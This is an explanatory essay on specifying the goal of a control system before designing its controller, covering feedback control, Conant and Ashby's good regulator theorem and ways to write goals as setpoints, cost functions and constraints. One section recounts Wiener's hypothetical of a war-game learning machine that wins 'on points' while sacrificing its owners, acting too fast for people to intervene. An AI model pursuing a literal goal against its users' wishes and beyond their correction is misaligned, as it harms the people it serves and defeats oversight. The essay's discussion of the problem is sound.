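# Specifying the goal of a control system before designing its controller

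## How a control system and its goal are described

A control system acts on a process to keep its behaviour close to what somebody wants. A thermostat and a furnace keep a house warm, an autopilot keeps an aircraft on its glide path, and the float valve in a cistern shuts off the water at the same height after every flush. Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with designing such systems. Cybernetics, a field that took shape in the 1940s, applies much of the same thinking to animals, brains and societies. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) repeats the mathematician Norbert Wiener's definition of the field as "the science of control and communication, in the animal and the machine".

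The goal of a control system usually starts out vague, such as a comfortable house or moving traffic. A machine cannot compare a measurement with a vague goal, so somebody has to turn the goal into a number, a range or a formula. Engineers call the full written statement of what the system must do its specification. The other terms are easiest to learn from the example of a single heated room.

### Once round the loop

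*Multivariable Feedback Control* (Skogestad and Postlethwaite, 2005) gives the example of a heated room. The heater supplies 2000 watts, which keeps the room at a steady 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside. The room therefore loses 2000 watts through its walls and draughts, or 100 watts for each degree of difference between inside and outside. The task is to keep the room's temperature constant to within one degree.

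The room is the plant, the thing under control, though Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, counts the heater as part of the plant. The room's temperature is the controlled variable, and the setpoint is 20 °C, the value at which the temperature should stay. The controller, or regulator, works out how much heat to supply. Disturbances are outside influences that push the temperature off the setpoint, and the main one here is the weather.

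A thermometer measures the room's temperature. The controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint to get the error, then uses the error to compute an action, in this case how much power the heater should deliver. The heater delivers that power, the room warms or cools, and the thermometer takes its next reading, which reflects the combined effects of the heater and the weather. Engineers call this closed-loop or feedback control because the signals run in a circle. A heater on a timer, with no thermometer, would be open-loop.

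The controller acts on the sensor's reading, which may differ from the quantity that people care about. The Pearson chapter points out that if the thermostat is in a living room with a roaring fire, the error can be zero while somebody working in the study is uncomfortably cold.

The crudest controller has two actions, on and off. An ordinary thermostat lights the furnace when the room falls slightly below the setpoint and puts it out when the room has risen slightly above, so that the temperature saws up and down around the setpoint all day. A finer controller makes the extra heat proportional to the error, and an energy balance shows how well that works. Let T be the room temperature, U the outdoor temperature, Q the heater power in watts and C the heat capacity of the air in the room, which Skogestad and Postlethwaite put at 100,000 joules per degree. Then

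C · dT/dt = Q + 100 · (U − T).

After any sudden change, the room gets 63 per cent of the way to its new temperature in C/100 = 1000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the outdoor temperature drops to −5 °C and the heater stays at 2000 watts, the room cools to 15 °C. If the controller instead adds 900 watts for each degree of error, the room settles well inside the one-degree band at 19.5 °C, where the heater supplies the 2450 watts that the walls lose.

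However, half a degree of error remains, and this controller cannot eliminate it because it adds extra heat only when there is an error. A controller that adds K watts per degree leaves an error of 100/(100 + K) times the fall outdoors. Raising K shrinks the error, but real plants have delays, so too strong a correction overshoots, the next overshoots the other way, and the loop becomes unstable. The squeal of a public-address system with the volume too high is a familiar example. Makers of steam-engine governors instead added mechanisms that accumulate the error over time, so that the correction keeps growing as long as the error lasts. This can bring the steady error to zero when the disturbance is constant, such as a cold spell that stays at −5 °C.

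### Holding a value and following one

Regulation means holding a fixed setpoint, such as keeping a room at 20 °C in any weather. Often the setpoint changes. In the Pearson example, the thermostat is set to 55 °F overnight and steps up to 65 °F at six in the morning. An aircraft's autopilot has to follow a descending path to the runway. Following a changing reference is called tracking, and a system built to do this is called a servo.

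Regulation and tracking can each be described as a form of the other. Zywno's *Control Objectives* treats regulation as tracking with a constant reference. Ashby instead treated tracking as regulation. If x has to copy y, the goal is to hold x − y at zero. A searchlight following an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles relative to the ground, but the angle between the beam and the aircraft stays at zero. Likewise, a driver on a winding lane keeps turning the wheel to hold the distance between car and verge almost constant. Any target can therefore be written as "keep the outcome constant at *a*", provided the right outcome is chosen, and the system can still move while its goal stays constant.

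Somebody or something outside the loop sets the target, *a*. Ashby drew this as a separate input that the regulator must follow. If the regulator is perfect, disturbances don't affect the outcome, so whoever sets the target controls the outcome completely.

### Acting on the error or on its cause

The controller in the heated room detects cold weather only through its effect on the room's temperature. With a second thermometer outside, it could instead add 100 watts for every degree the outdoor temperature falls. When the outdoor temperature drops from 0 °C to −5 °C, the heater's output would rise by 500 watts at once, the added heat would offset the added heat loss, and the room would stay at 20 °C. Engineers call this feedforward. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call it cause-controlled regulation, in contrast to error-controlled regulation,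 which responds only after the room's temperature has changed.

Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow in cold air. A centre in the cow's brain is error-controlled: it increases the generation of heat in the muscles and liver only after the temperature of the blood has fallen. Yet they write that if a sensitive temperature recorder is placed in the brain and a stream of ice-cold air is driven past the animal, the temperature rises without any preliminary fall. This happens because nerves in the skin detect the cold air and the body reacts before any error arises. The reflex in the brain serves only as a reserve. Conant and Ashby give no measurements for the cow, so the example is best read as an illustration of the difference between reacting to an error and reacting to its cause.

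From this they conclude that error control is a "primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". An error-controlled regulator detects a disturbance only through its effect on the outcome. If it held the outcome perfectly still, it would have no information to act on, so some variation must reach the outcome. Governors that accumulate error have the same limit, since they remove a lasting error only after it has been there for a while. A regulator that observes the disturbance directly does not have this limit and can in principle be perfect.

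Cause control works only against causes that somebody has foreseen and can measure. If someone opens a window, the room might lose 125 watts per degree instead of 100. The outdoor thermometer reading doesn't change, so the heater stays at 2000 watts and the room cools to 16 °C. The proportional controller doesn't detect the open window either, but it holds the room at about 19.5 °C. *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of teaching slides on process control, gives this as the first advantage of feedback, which corrects a deviation whatever its source and requires very little knowledge of the process. Engineers therefore tend to use both methods. Demand for electricity rises at roughly predictable times of day, for example, so a power station can signal the boiler's controller in advance and leave feedback to correct the remaining deviation.

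### Five sets

Setpoints and errors suit quantities like temperature, but many goals have no single target number, and for these a more general description is useful. Conant and Ashby use one that Gerd Sommerhoff gave in *Analytical Biology* (1950) and Ashby later restated in terms of sets. It has five parts, which they illustrate with an airport. It also fits the heated room.

| Set | Contents | At the airport | In the heated room |
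|---|---|---|---|
| Z | all outcomes that may occur | every possible event, good and bad | every temperature the room might reach |
| G | the outcomes in Z that count as good | the "good" events | 19 to 21 °C |
| R | events in the regulator | events in the control tower | the heater power |
| S | events in the rest of the system | positions of aircraft, fuel left in their tanks | the heat the room would lose at 20 °C |
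| D | disturbances | snow, varying demands, mechanical emergencies | the outdoor temperature |

Three mappings connect them. A disturbance d produces an event φ(d) in the system and, directly or indirectly, an event ρ(d) in the regulator. Together these events produce an outcome, ψ(φ(d), ρ(d)). The regulator is good for the goal G if that outcome lies in G for every d in D. For example, when it is −5 °C outside, the room would lose 2500 watts at 20 °C, and any heater power between 2400 and 2600 watts puts the outcome in G. A setpoint specifies a single temperature, whereas a goal set only separates acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, so the regulator may have many good responses.

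The outcomes need not be numbers or have distances between them, so G can be a list of kinds of event. In another of the paper's examples, a hunter fires at a pheasant, and G is the set of events in which the shot hits the bird. Conant and Ashby are much less definite about the airport, where they put "good" in inverted commas and do not list the events that belong in G. Ashby had been a little more specific in 1956 about a railway signalman handling several trains at once, for whom an acceptable outcome "certainly" means no collision and "probably" means meeting other conditions too. Where success is a matter of degree, a formula that scores each outcome, called a cost function, can replace G.

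The airport example reflects the paper's opening, which lists three complex systems that people were then modelling in the hope of controlling them: the air traffic around New York, the hormone balances of the pregnant sheep, and the flows of money among banking centres. The paper's main result is a theorem that the simplest of the best possible regulators must, in a certain sense, be a model of the system it regulates. Traffic, physiology and banking return later as test cases, because people in each field have had to work out what belongs in G.

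### Purpose as feedback, and the place of the goal in design

Talking about the goal of a thermostat or a cow's brain would once have sounded mystical, because it seemed to make a future state the cause of a present one. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) made such talk respectable. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener's war work with the engineer Julian Bigelow. The two were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Their co-author, Arturo Rosenblueth, was a physiologist at Harvard.

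"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", a definition it acknowledges is vague. It defines a narrower class, teleological behaviour, more exactly as behaviour controlled by the margin of error between the object's present state and the goal. Because this error exists in the present, the definition does not require a future event to cause an earlier one. A target-seeking torpedo behaves teleologically. A clock does not, although people design clocks for a purpose, because its movement is not corrected toward a final condition. A snake striking at a frog does not either, because the strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to alter it.

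Rosenblueth and colleagues separated the purpose for which people build a machine from the goal its own feedback drives it toward. They also compared patients with disease of the cerebellum to a machine whose feedback overshoots. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

Engineers work on the goal at more than one stage of a design. Skogestad and Postlethwaite divide control design into fourteen steps. Engineers first study the plant and obtain initial information about the control objectives. They choose the variables to control in step four, write performance specifications "based on the overall control objectives" in step eight, and design the controller only in step nine. *Teaching Modern Control System Analysis and Design* (Bishop and Dorf, 2001) describes a shorter sequence for students, who also start by establishing the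 control goals. They then identify the variables to control and write the specifications before moving on to the configuration, the model and the controller.

One worked example is an automated system that an anaesthetist uses to control the depth of a patient's anaesthesia. Most anaesthetists regard mean arterial pressure as the most reliable measure of that depth, so the goal is to bring it to any setpoint the anaesthetist chooses and hold it there despite disturbances such as the surgeon's incisions. The five specifications cover how quickly the pressure settles after the setpoint changes, how far it overshoots, how closely it tracks the setpoint, how well the system rejects disturbances, and how sensitive the system is to changes in its own components or in the patient.

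Both sequences include a return to earlier steps. At Skogestad and Postlethwaite's tenth step, the engineer checks the finished design against the specifications and, if it doesn't meet them, changes either the type of controller or the specifications. They remark that control courses and textbooks usually concentrate on steps nine and ten.

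## Why good control cannot be defined without a goal

Engineers teach design sequences that start from the control objectives. An argument from the early decades of cybernetics explains why a design needs objectives at all. With G standing for the set of outcomes that count as good, it goes like this:

1. A regulator succeeds or fails only relative to some G.
2. A regulator that is good for one G can be bad for another, on the same plant and against the same disturbances.
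3. A machine acts on the G that its makers build into it, and not on the wish behind that G.
4. Therefore anyone who wants good control has to supply a G, and the control will serve the wish only as far as G matches it.

Ashby supplied most of the case for the first two lines, and Wiener argued for the third.

The heated room illustrates the first two. Suppose a controller holds the room at 20 °C while it is −5 °C outside, which takes 2500 watts. For somebody working at a desk, G is 19 to 21 °C and the controller is good. If the owner instead goes away for the winter and only wants to keep the pipes from freezing at little expense, G might be 4 to 6 °C, which takes 1000 watts. The same controller then keeps the room outside that range all winter and uses two and a half times the power, although the room, heater and weather are unchanged.

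Without a goal G, there is no fact about whether a controller is good. The advice to write G down before designing the controller does not follow from this. An engineer could build a dozen controllers, watch them all run, and only then decide which outcomes count as good. Whether each controller was good would still depend on G, even though G was chosen last.

G need not be written down. The essay *the legend of john henry's cerebellum* recounts Ashby's 1956 argument that people can build a machine that solves problems its designer could not, as long as they can recognise a solution. G then exists only as somebody's ability to tell good results from bad, and the essay concludes that everything depends on how well that ability works. Designers who disagree about whether goals can be settled in advance can still agree that good control cannot be defined without a goal, because their dispute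 is about timing.

### Merits that mention no goal

The claim that success is always relative to the goal G can seem too strong, because engineers praise controllers for being stable, quick or steady, and they can measure all three without referring to a goal.

Ashby wrote in 1956 that "stability is not always good", even though people commonly think of it as desirable. His reason was that a system may keep returning to a state that is undesirable for other reasons. For example, a thermostat set to 35 °C by mistake can be as stable as one set to 20 °C.

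Measuring an organ's efficiency requires first stating what the organ is for. Conant and Ashby wrote that two centuries earlier, people had assumed that whatever the heart did was right. Hydraulic engineers now know what a heart should do as a pump, so they can measure how efficiently it does this. Conant and Ashby hoped that the theory of regulation would provide similar criteria for the brain.

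Yet the same paper contains the most serious attempt to define successful regulation without G. Alongside the goal set, it mentions two other standards of success. One applies when outcomes lie on a numerical scale and asks whether their root-mean-square, a kind of average size, is small enough. The other asks whether the entropy of the outcomes is small enough. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes scatter. If outcome z occurs with probability p(z), then

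H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

The result, in bits, is zero when the same outcome occurs every time, one when two outcomes are equally likely, and two when four are. Conant and Ashby chose entropy because it works even when people can only sort outcomes into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl. For the rest of the paper, "successful regulation" means that H(Z) is as small as possible. G does not appear in the theorem that follows or its proof.

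### The good regulator theorem

The theorem concerns a regulator that responds to events in a system. Each event in S has a fixed probability, and a regulator is described by a table of how often it makes each response in R to each event in S. A regulator is optimal if no other table gives a lower H(Z). The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping h from S to R, which means it always makes the same response to a given event.

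The proof rests on the fact that entropy falls when an uneven split becomes more uneven. Suppose that an optimal regulator, faced with one particular event, sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes a response that leads to z₂. Suppose also that, over all events together, z₁ occurs 60 per cent of the time and z₂ 40 per cent. The entropy is then 0.97 bits. If the regulator shifted towards the first response whenever that event came up, so that the overall split became 70 to 30, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. The regulator was therefore not optimal after all. (From an even split, a shift in either direction would lower the entropy.)

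So all the responses that an optimal regulator makes to any one event must lead to the same outcome. If it makes several different responses to an event, it can do equally well with just one of them. Choosing one response for each event gives the mapping h.

Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping". In the heated room, h turns a heat loss of 2500 watts into a heater power of 2500 watts. But h may also map every event to the same response, so a heater with one fixed output could count as a model of the weather. The paper's title also refers to every good regulator, while the theorem covers only the simplest. Conant and Ashby concede this in their comments, calling optimal regulators that are not models "unnecessarily complex".

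### A controller that always crashes

The entropy standard has a worse problem than the vagueness of the word "model". Imagine four systems for guiding aircraft into an airport with two runways, north and south. G contains every safe landing.

| Controller | Entropy of outcomes | Share of flights in G |
|---|---|---|
| crashes every aircraft in the same way | 0 bits | 0% |
| lands every aircraft on the north runway | 0 bits | 100% |
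| lands 99 in 100 on the north runway and crashes the other | 0.08 bits | 99% |
| lands half on each runway | 1 bit | 100% |

The controller that always crashes is optimal by the entropy standard. It scores as well as the one that always lands on the north runway, and better than the one that lands every aircraft safely but uses both runways. The controller that kills the people on one flight in a hundred also scores far better than the safe one that uses both runways.

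If "north" and "south" count as a single outcome, "landed", because nobody cares which runway an aircraft uses, the safe controller's entropy drops to zero. But that only equals the entropy of the controller that always crashes. Merging the outcomes also requires a judgement about which differences between them matter, and that judgement is already part of a goal. Gershenson and Heylighen argue more generally in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* that the observer ascribes states and probabilities to a system, and therefore its entropy. By their account, an ant colony may or may not count as self-organizing, depending on the level at which the observer describes it.

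Conant and Ashby thought that the two numerical standards, entropy and root-mean-square, tend to agree, since both are zero when the outcome is perfectly constant. This is true if one measures deviations from the value where the outcomes settle, but the standards can disagree if one measures from a target. If a room stays at exactly 15 °C when the setpoint is 20 °C, its temperature has zero entropy but a root-mean-square error of five degrees.

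A recent measure related to the entropy standard has the same weakness. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) scores a regulator by how much it shortens the shortest possible description of a system's output, compared with the output when the regulator is off. The output is an error signal weighted for the task, so the choice of signal reflects the goal, but only partly. For the simplest kind of random fluctuation, Ruffini gives the entropy as ½ log(2πeσ²), where σ is the typical size of the fluctuations. The formula leaves out the average error, so a room that wavers by a tenth of a degree around 5 °C scores the same as one that wavers by that much around 20 °C, even if the setpoint is 20 °C.

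Entropy is still useful once someone has specified the value that outcomes should cluster around. Low scatter is then a sensible measure of how well a regulator keeps them there. In ordinary engineering, someone has usually chosen that value before anyone calculates an entropy, which may be why it is easy to miss that entropy doesn't specify it.

The theorem still holds if G replaces entropy, though it becomes almost obvious. Suppose a regulator always gets the outcome into G. It may respond to the same event in different ways, but each of those responses must put the outcome in G. Choosing one of them for each event again gives a mapping from S to R, but the mapping now depends on G. At −5 °C outside, the mapping gives 2500 watts for the person at the desk and 1000 watts for the owner who is away.

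### Repairs to the theorem

Later critics have mostly objected to the theorem's use of the word "model" rather than "good". *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result "correct but trivial". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) writes that the original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a work of mathematics, because a mapping from events to responses is not what people usually mean by a model. A regulator can satisfy the theorem without internally reconstructing the system's state.

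Wentworth's repair adds an information bottleneck, a limit on how much of what the regulator has observed can reach its later decisions. He argues that, under fairly general conditions, the simplest optimal regulator must then build an internal model of the system. Similarly, an air traffic controller who can leave only a short note for the next shift, which may have to deal with anything, should record where the aircraft are. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the entropy version to regulators with imperfect knowledge of the system and to outcomes that depend partly on chance. This makes the theorem more widely applicable, but entropy still measures only how predictable the outcome is, not whether it is a landing or a crash.

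*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reintroduces G. It describes an agent and its environment as two machines coupled in a feedback loop, and defines G as a set of joint states of the two. G can therefore restrict the environment, such as the temperature of a room with a thermostat (19 to 25 °C in the paper's example), or the agent itself, such as an animal's body temperature.

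The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of joint states that meets three conditions:

- it is not empty;
- once the coupled system is in the set, it never leaves;
- the whole set lies inside G.

In the aircraft example, the states in which every aircraft is a wreck meet the first two conditions, since wrecked aircraft stay wrecked. They fail the third, which is the only condition that mentions G. Without that condition, every agent would be a good regulator, because the set of all possible joint states is not empty and the system can never leave it. This seems to be the clearest support for the first premise, because it does not depend on the oddities of entropy and it holds for any pair of machines that the definition covers.

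The definition is also lenient because it requires success to last from only some starting states. A heater that can hold a warm room at 20 °C but can never warm a cold one would satisfy it.

Virgo and colleagues use this definition to prove a different theorem about models. Whenever an agent is a good regulator, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently when sensor readings arrive. These beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for the many simple artificial agents that do their tasks with no apparent internal model.

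### Where the good set comes from

Virgo and colleagues treat the goal G as something the observer imposes, and do not expect it to be a physical property of the system. If the observer is a robot's designer, G is part of the specification, and if the observer is a biologist studying an organism, G stands in for some knowledge or hypothesis about how the organism evolved. Two observers may attribute different goals to the same machine.

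Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, took the same view of organization in general, holding that none is good in an absolute sense. The notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* explains that he meant by a system's organization the rule that determines its future states from its present ones. A controller wired to a plant has such a rule, and one can describe it completely without knowing whether it is good. Gershenson and Heylighen quote his remark that much of the theory of organization will concern properties that are "relational between observer and thing".

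Two observers can agree on every fact about what a controller will do and still disagree about whether it is good, because they want different things, as the desk worker and the absent owner do. Once they agree on G, whether the agent keeps the system inside it depends on how the machines behave, and either observer can be wrong about that. Some choices of G may be more reasonable than others, but the theory of regulation does not determine which to choose.

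### Wiener's argument about purposes

The third premise is needed to show that a machine will pursue the wrong goal, since nothing so far does. Its best-known defence is in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), adapted from a lecture Wiener gave in Chicago in December 1959. He argued against the belief that a machine can never originate anything and must therefore always remain subject to the people who made it.

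Wiener's main counterexample was an IBM machine that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machines scored each possible move by adding up fixed-weight quantities, such as the value of pieces gained and how freely the pieces could move. A learning machine also reviewed the record of earlier games and adjusted the weights to fit those that had gone with wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of working and training, such machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. The programmer no longer fully understood why the machine chose its moves.

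Learning of this kind changes the weights but not the definition of winning. In checkers that does no harm, because the rules define a win exactly and the players want nothing else from the game. Wiener then asked what would happen if people used learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars because, he wrote, humanity would probably be wiped out before it had enough experience, and the techniques of war would have changed in any case. It would have to learn from a war game, and somebody would have to write the rules for who wins. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine would be likely to find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival.

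Wiener's warning applied to machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once they have started them, because the action is so "fast and irrevocable" that they lack the information to step in before it is over. People who use such a machine, he wrote, had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener stressed information because he saw human action as a feedback process. An off switch is useless to somebody who does not know when to press it. Wiener compared this problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand, because the body does not send back proper information about its position. The operator of a machine that works faster than people can follow may be equally helpless, even with every control in reach. Wiener noted that even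 if people can in principle understand what a machine is doing, they may not do so until long after it has finished the task.

These conditions give a reason to settle the goal early, which the logic alone did not. If the heating is set to 35 °C by mistake, someone notices within the hour and turns it down. The mistake wastes only a little fuel, so the goal didn't have to be right beforehand. Nobody can correct the war machine in this way, so its goal has to be right before it starts. Most plants fall between these two cases, and the case for settling the goal early is stronger the faster the machine acts and the harder its effects are to undo.

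The article contains little evidence about real machines. The war machine was hypothetical, and several of Wiener's other cases are folk tales and stories about magic that takes wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. But the premise needs little evidence in the case Wiener had in mind, because a machine that scores outcomes by a fixed rule does not respond to the wish behind the rule. The argument does not establish how often or how badly the rule and the wish fail to match in practice, which is an empirical question.

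### Machines that work out what people mean

One objection is that machines need not take instructions as literally as the magic in the stories does. Someone who asks a house-sitter to keep the place warm doesn't have to specify a temperature range, because the house-sitter knows roughly what people find comfortable and wouldn't run up an enormous heating bill. If a machine could interpret its instructions equally well, it might not need an exact goal, and the third premise would fail.

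The usual reply is that "do what is meant" is itself a goal, and somebody has to specify it. The five-set description can state this goal precisely. Let w be what the owner wants and z the resulting temperature. For a machine that interprets the owner's wishes, an outcome is the pair (w, z), and the goal set G contains the pairs in which z satisfies w. The goal is now a relation between temperatures and wishes instead of a list of temperatures, much as Ashby turned the task of copying a moving signal into holding a difference at zero. Ordinary thermostats already use a crude form of this, since they follow whatever number the owner sets on the dial, whereas an interpreting machine has to infer what the owner wants.

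Someone still has to decide what the machine should infer. If one person in the house wants 18 °C and another wants 22 °C, someone has to choose whose wish counts as w. They also have to decide whether w is what the owner wants this evening or what the owner would want after seeing the fuel bill, and how sure the machine should be before it acts without asking. Each answer gives a different G, and a machine that does well by one may do badly by another.

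The machine also has to get its information about w from somewhere. In *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), Ashby argued that people and computers alike can select appropriately to a degree better than chance only by receiving and processing information. However clever a machine is, it cannot reliably pick the outcome someone intended unless it receives evidence of what they intended. In *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, a collection of Ashby's writings, Conant (1981) placed Ashby's later paper "Setting Goals in Cybernetic Systems" (1972) among those on information flows, separate from those on regulation and control.

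Wiener's argument also applies to machines that do not take their instructions literally. He expected unsatisfactory results whenever two agencies foreign to each other pursue a common purpose without communicating fully about it. Better interpretation makes the communication more complete, but it also gives the machine more discretion, which worried Wiener for a different reason. He observed that slaveholders wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". A clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. Similarly, the more a machine interprets its instructions, the more its behaviour depends on its own reading of them.

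The reply shows that an interpreting machine still has a goal, and that without one nobody could call its interpretations right or wrong. It does not show that the goal must be exact. A defender of such machines can accept this and still argue that a rough instruction to a good interpreter will go wrong less often than a precise formula written in a hurry. That may well be true in many cases, and logic alone cannot settle it. Much depends on Wiener's conditions, because a machine that can ask its owner before it acts, and whose actions the owner can reverse, can work with a much vaguer instruction than one that gets a single attempt.

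## Ways to write a goal down

An engineer could write down the goal of keeping a room comfortable without wasting heat as a setpoint, a range, a path through time, a cost function, a set of constraints, a ranked list or a formula in temporal logic. The choice matters because each form leaves something out, and two forms can rank the same two controllers differently. The room from earlier loses 100 watts for each degree of difference between inside and outside, so it needs 2000 watts to stay at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outdoors.

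### Values, ranges and paths

The simplest form is a setpoint. If T is the room's temperature, the goal is

T = 20 °C.

A setpoint gives the direction and size of every error. It doesn't specify how bad an error is, or whether an error of two degrees for one hour is worse than one degree for two hours. It also omits the aim of avoiding waste, so a heater running at full power beside an open window meets the goal if the room stays at 20 °C.

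A range replaces the single value with limits:

19 °C ≤ T ≤ 21 °C.

A goal can be written as a range, such as a range of temperatures, with every value inside it equally good and every value outside it equally bad. This suits goals that have limits but no best value, and Ashby thought survival was one of them. In *Design for a Brain*, he defined an animal's essential variables as those that are closely related to survival and closely linked to each other, so that a marked change in one sooner or later causes marked changes in the others. Shortening a man's hair from 4 inches to 1 is trivial, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 is quickly fatal. If a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops too, its body cools to room temperature and bacteria multiply in its tissues. By this definition, an animal survives as long as its behaviour takes no essential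 variable outside given limits.

Ashby thought that experimenters could find a species' essential variables by starting its members from many different states. A large initial change in an essential variable leads to deviations that keep growing until the animal has become something very different, while in other variables the deviations pass. He conceded that the division isn't sharp and asked only for a rough order of importance. There is no such test for machines, and in his later book Ashby assumed that "outside considerations" had already settled which states were acceptable.

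In the heated room, the range allows a controller to save 100 watts by holding 19 °C instead of 20 °C, but does not require it to. Separate ranges for each variable also can't express a limit on their combination. If 21 °C is comfortable in dry air but stifling in humid air, the good set of temperature and humidity pairs has a more complicated shape than a box.

A reference trajectory is a setpoint that changes with time, for example

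T = 20 °C from 07:00 to 22:00, and 16 °C overnight.

With the outdoor temperature at 0 °C, this saves about 3.6 of the 48 kilowatt-hours the room would otherwise use in a day. The reference trajectory reduces waste only because somebody decided in advance when heat would be wasted. It is also stricter than the occupants need. They may not care whether the room warms up at 6:30 or 6:50, but the trajectory jumps by four degrees at exactly 7:00, and no real heater can warm a room instantly. Some error is therefore unavoidable, and the trajectory doesn't specify which errors matter.

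### What a weight means

A cost function gives every course of events one number, and the controller with the lowest number wins. A simple one for the room is

J = (kilowatt-hours of heat) + w × (degree-hours below 20 °C),

where a degree-hour is one degree of cold for one hour. The weight w is a rate of exchange between the two aims. If w is 0.5, the designer would burn up to half a kilowatt-hour to spare the occupants one degree-hour.

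The room has an exchange rate too, since keeping it one degree warmer for an hour takes 0.1 kilowatt-hours. The best controller holds the room at 20 °C if w is above 0.1 and never turns the heater on if w is below 0.1. Holding a temperature in between is never best, because both rates stay the same however cold the room gets.

Few people want a heating system like that, and squaring the terms avoids it. Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, gives the usual quadratic form as

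J = ∫ (u² + ρ²e²) dt,

where u is the control signal, e is the error and ρ sets the importance of error relative to effort. Each further degree of error now costs more than the last. Let u be the heater's power in kilowatts. A room that settles e degrees below 20 °C uses 2 − 0.1e kilowatts, and the cost is lowest when

e = 0.2 / (0.01 + ρ²).

With ρ = 1 the room settles at 19.8 °C, with ρ = 0.3 at 18 °C, and with ρ = 0.1 at 10 °C. At each of these temperatures, cooling the room very slightly more would increase the error term by as much as it reduced the effort term.

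The setpoint in the formula is always 20 °C, but the room may settle at a different temperature, which also depends on the weather. If the outdoor temperature falls to −5 °C, the controller with ρ = 0.3 lets the room cool from 18 °C to 17.5 °C, because keeping the room warm now takes more power. Engineers can remove this shift by defining u as the difference between the heating power and the power needed to hold the setpoint, but the formula then penalises that difference rather than heat use itself. The choice of ρ also depends on the units, so somebody who measures power in watts has to make ρ a thousand times larger to get the same behaviour.

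Minimising a weighted sum can also exclude a sensible compromise. Suppose three designs score 0, 6 and 10 for discomfort and 10, 6 and 0 for waste. No design beats the middle one on both scores. But the two extreme designs average 5 on each score, so whatever the weights, at least one of them has a lower weighted sum than the middle design. If the designer instead minimises the worse of the two scores, the middle design is chosen, because its worse score is 6 and the other designs' is 10.

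Frank writes that optimisation forces people to state their criteria exactly, but that it is only as good as their assumptions. For instance, a controller optimised using a formula with no term for robustness may perform poorly when the plant differs from the engineer's model.

### Two records and four measures

Even ignoring the cost of heat, people can disagree about which of two temperature records is better. Suppose heater A keeps the room 1 degree too cold for a ten-hour day, while heater B leaves it 4 degrees too cold for the first hour and exactly right for the other nine.

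| Measure of error | Record A | Record B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute errors | 10 | 4 | B |
| Sum of squared errors | 10 | 16 | A |
| Peak error | 1 degree | 4 degrees | A |
| Time more than half a degree off | 10 hours | 1 hour | B |

Any of these measures can be the right choice, depending on what the system is for. The absolute sum suits harm that builds up in proportion to the error, and peak error suits something that a single large deviation would ruin, such as a tray of seedlings. Time outside the band would suit a tenancy agreement under which the landlord is judged by how many hours the flat is too cold. Squaring penalises large errors more heavily than small ones. Cámara, Weyns and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties* that control systems designed to minimise squared error tend to eliminate large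 errors.

Choosing the type of measure may not determine whether A or B wins. If the engineer raises each hour's error to a power p before adding up, A scores 10 whatever p is and B scores 4 to the power p, so the winner changes when p is about 1.66. Likewise, if the band extends one and a half degrees on each side instead of half a degree, A wins because it never leaves the band, while B is outside it for an hour.

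In 1956, Ashby imagined an easier choice between two water-baths, after testing each for a day against similar disturbances. The better one was obvious because its temperature record was plainly steadier and gave no information about the heat or cold that had reached the bath. Heaters A and B each do better than the other at some time of day, so somebody has to decide how to add up their performance over the whole day.

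The same problem arises with disturbances, since a controller has to cope with many of them. Frank describes two common measures of how strongly a system amplifies disturbances that oscillate at different frequencies. The H₂ norm averages the amplification over all frequencies, while the H∞ norm is the greatest amplification at any frequency. Minimising the H∞ norm gives some protection against the worst case, possibly at the expense of the average.

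### Constraints

A hard constraint is a condition that must hold whatever the cost. For the room, an engineer might write

minimise the heat used, subject to T ≥ 19 °C whenever somebody is in the room.

Saving heat can no longer justify a colder room while somebody is in it. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from spacecraft, which turn by spinning heavy wheels inside them. The controller must never command a wheel speed above the maximum allowed. This limit is meant to prevent damage, and it applies even when exceeding it would improve performance.

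However, a constraint may be impossible to meet. If the heater can supply at most 3 kilowatts, it can't hold the room at 19 °C once the outdoor temperature falls below −11 °C. No controller then meets the specification, and the constraint doesn't rank a controller that lets the room cool to 18 °C above one that lets it cool to 5 °C, as a cost function would.

### Ranked lists

A ranked list puts the goals in order and uses a lower goal only to break ties in the higher ones. For the room, it might be:

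1. as few degree-hours below 20 °C as possible;
2. among controllers that tie on cold, as little heat as possible.

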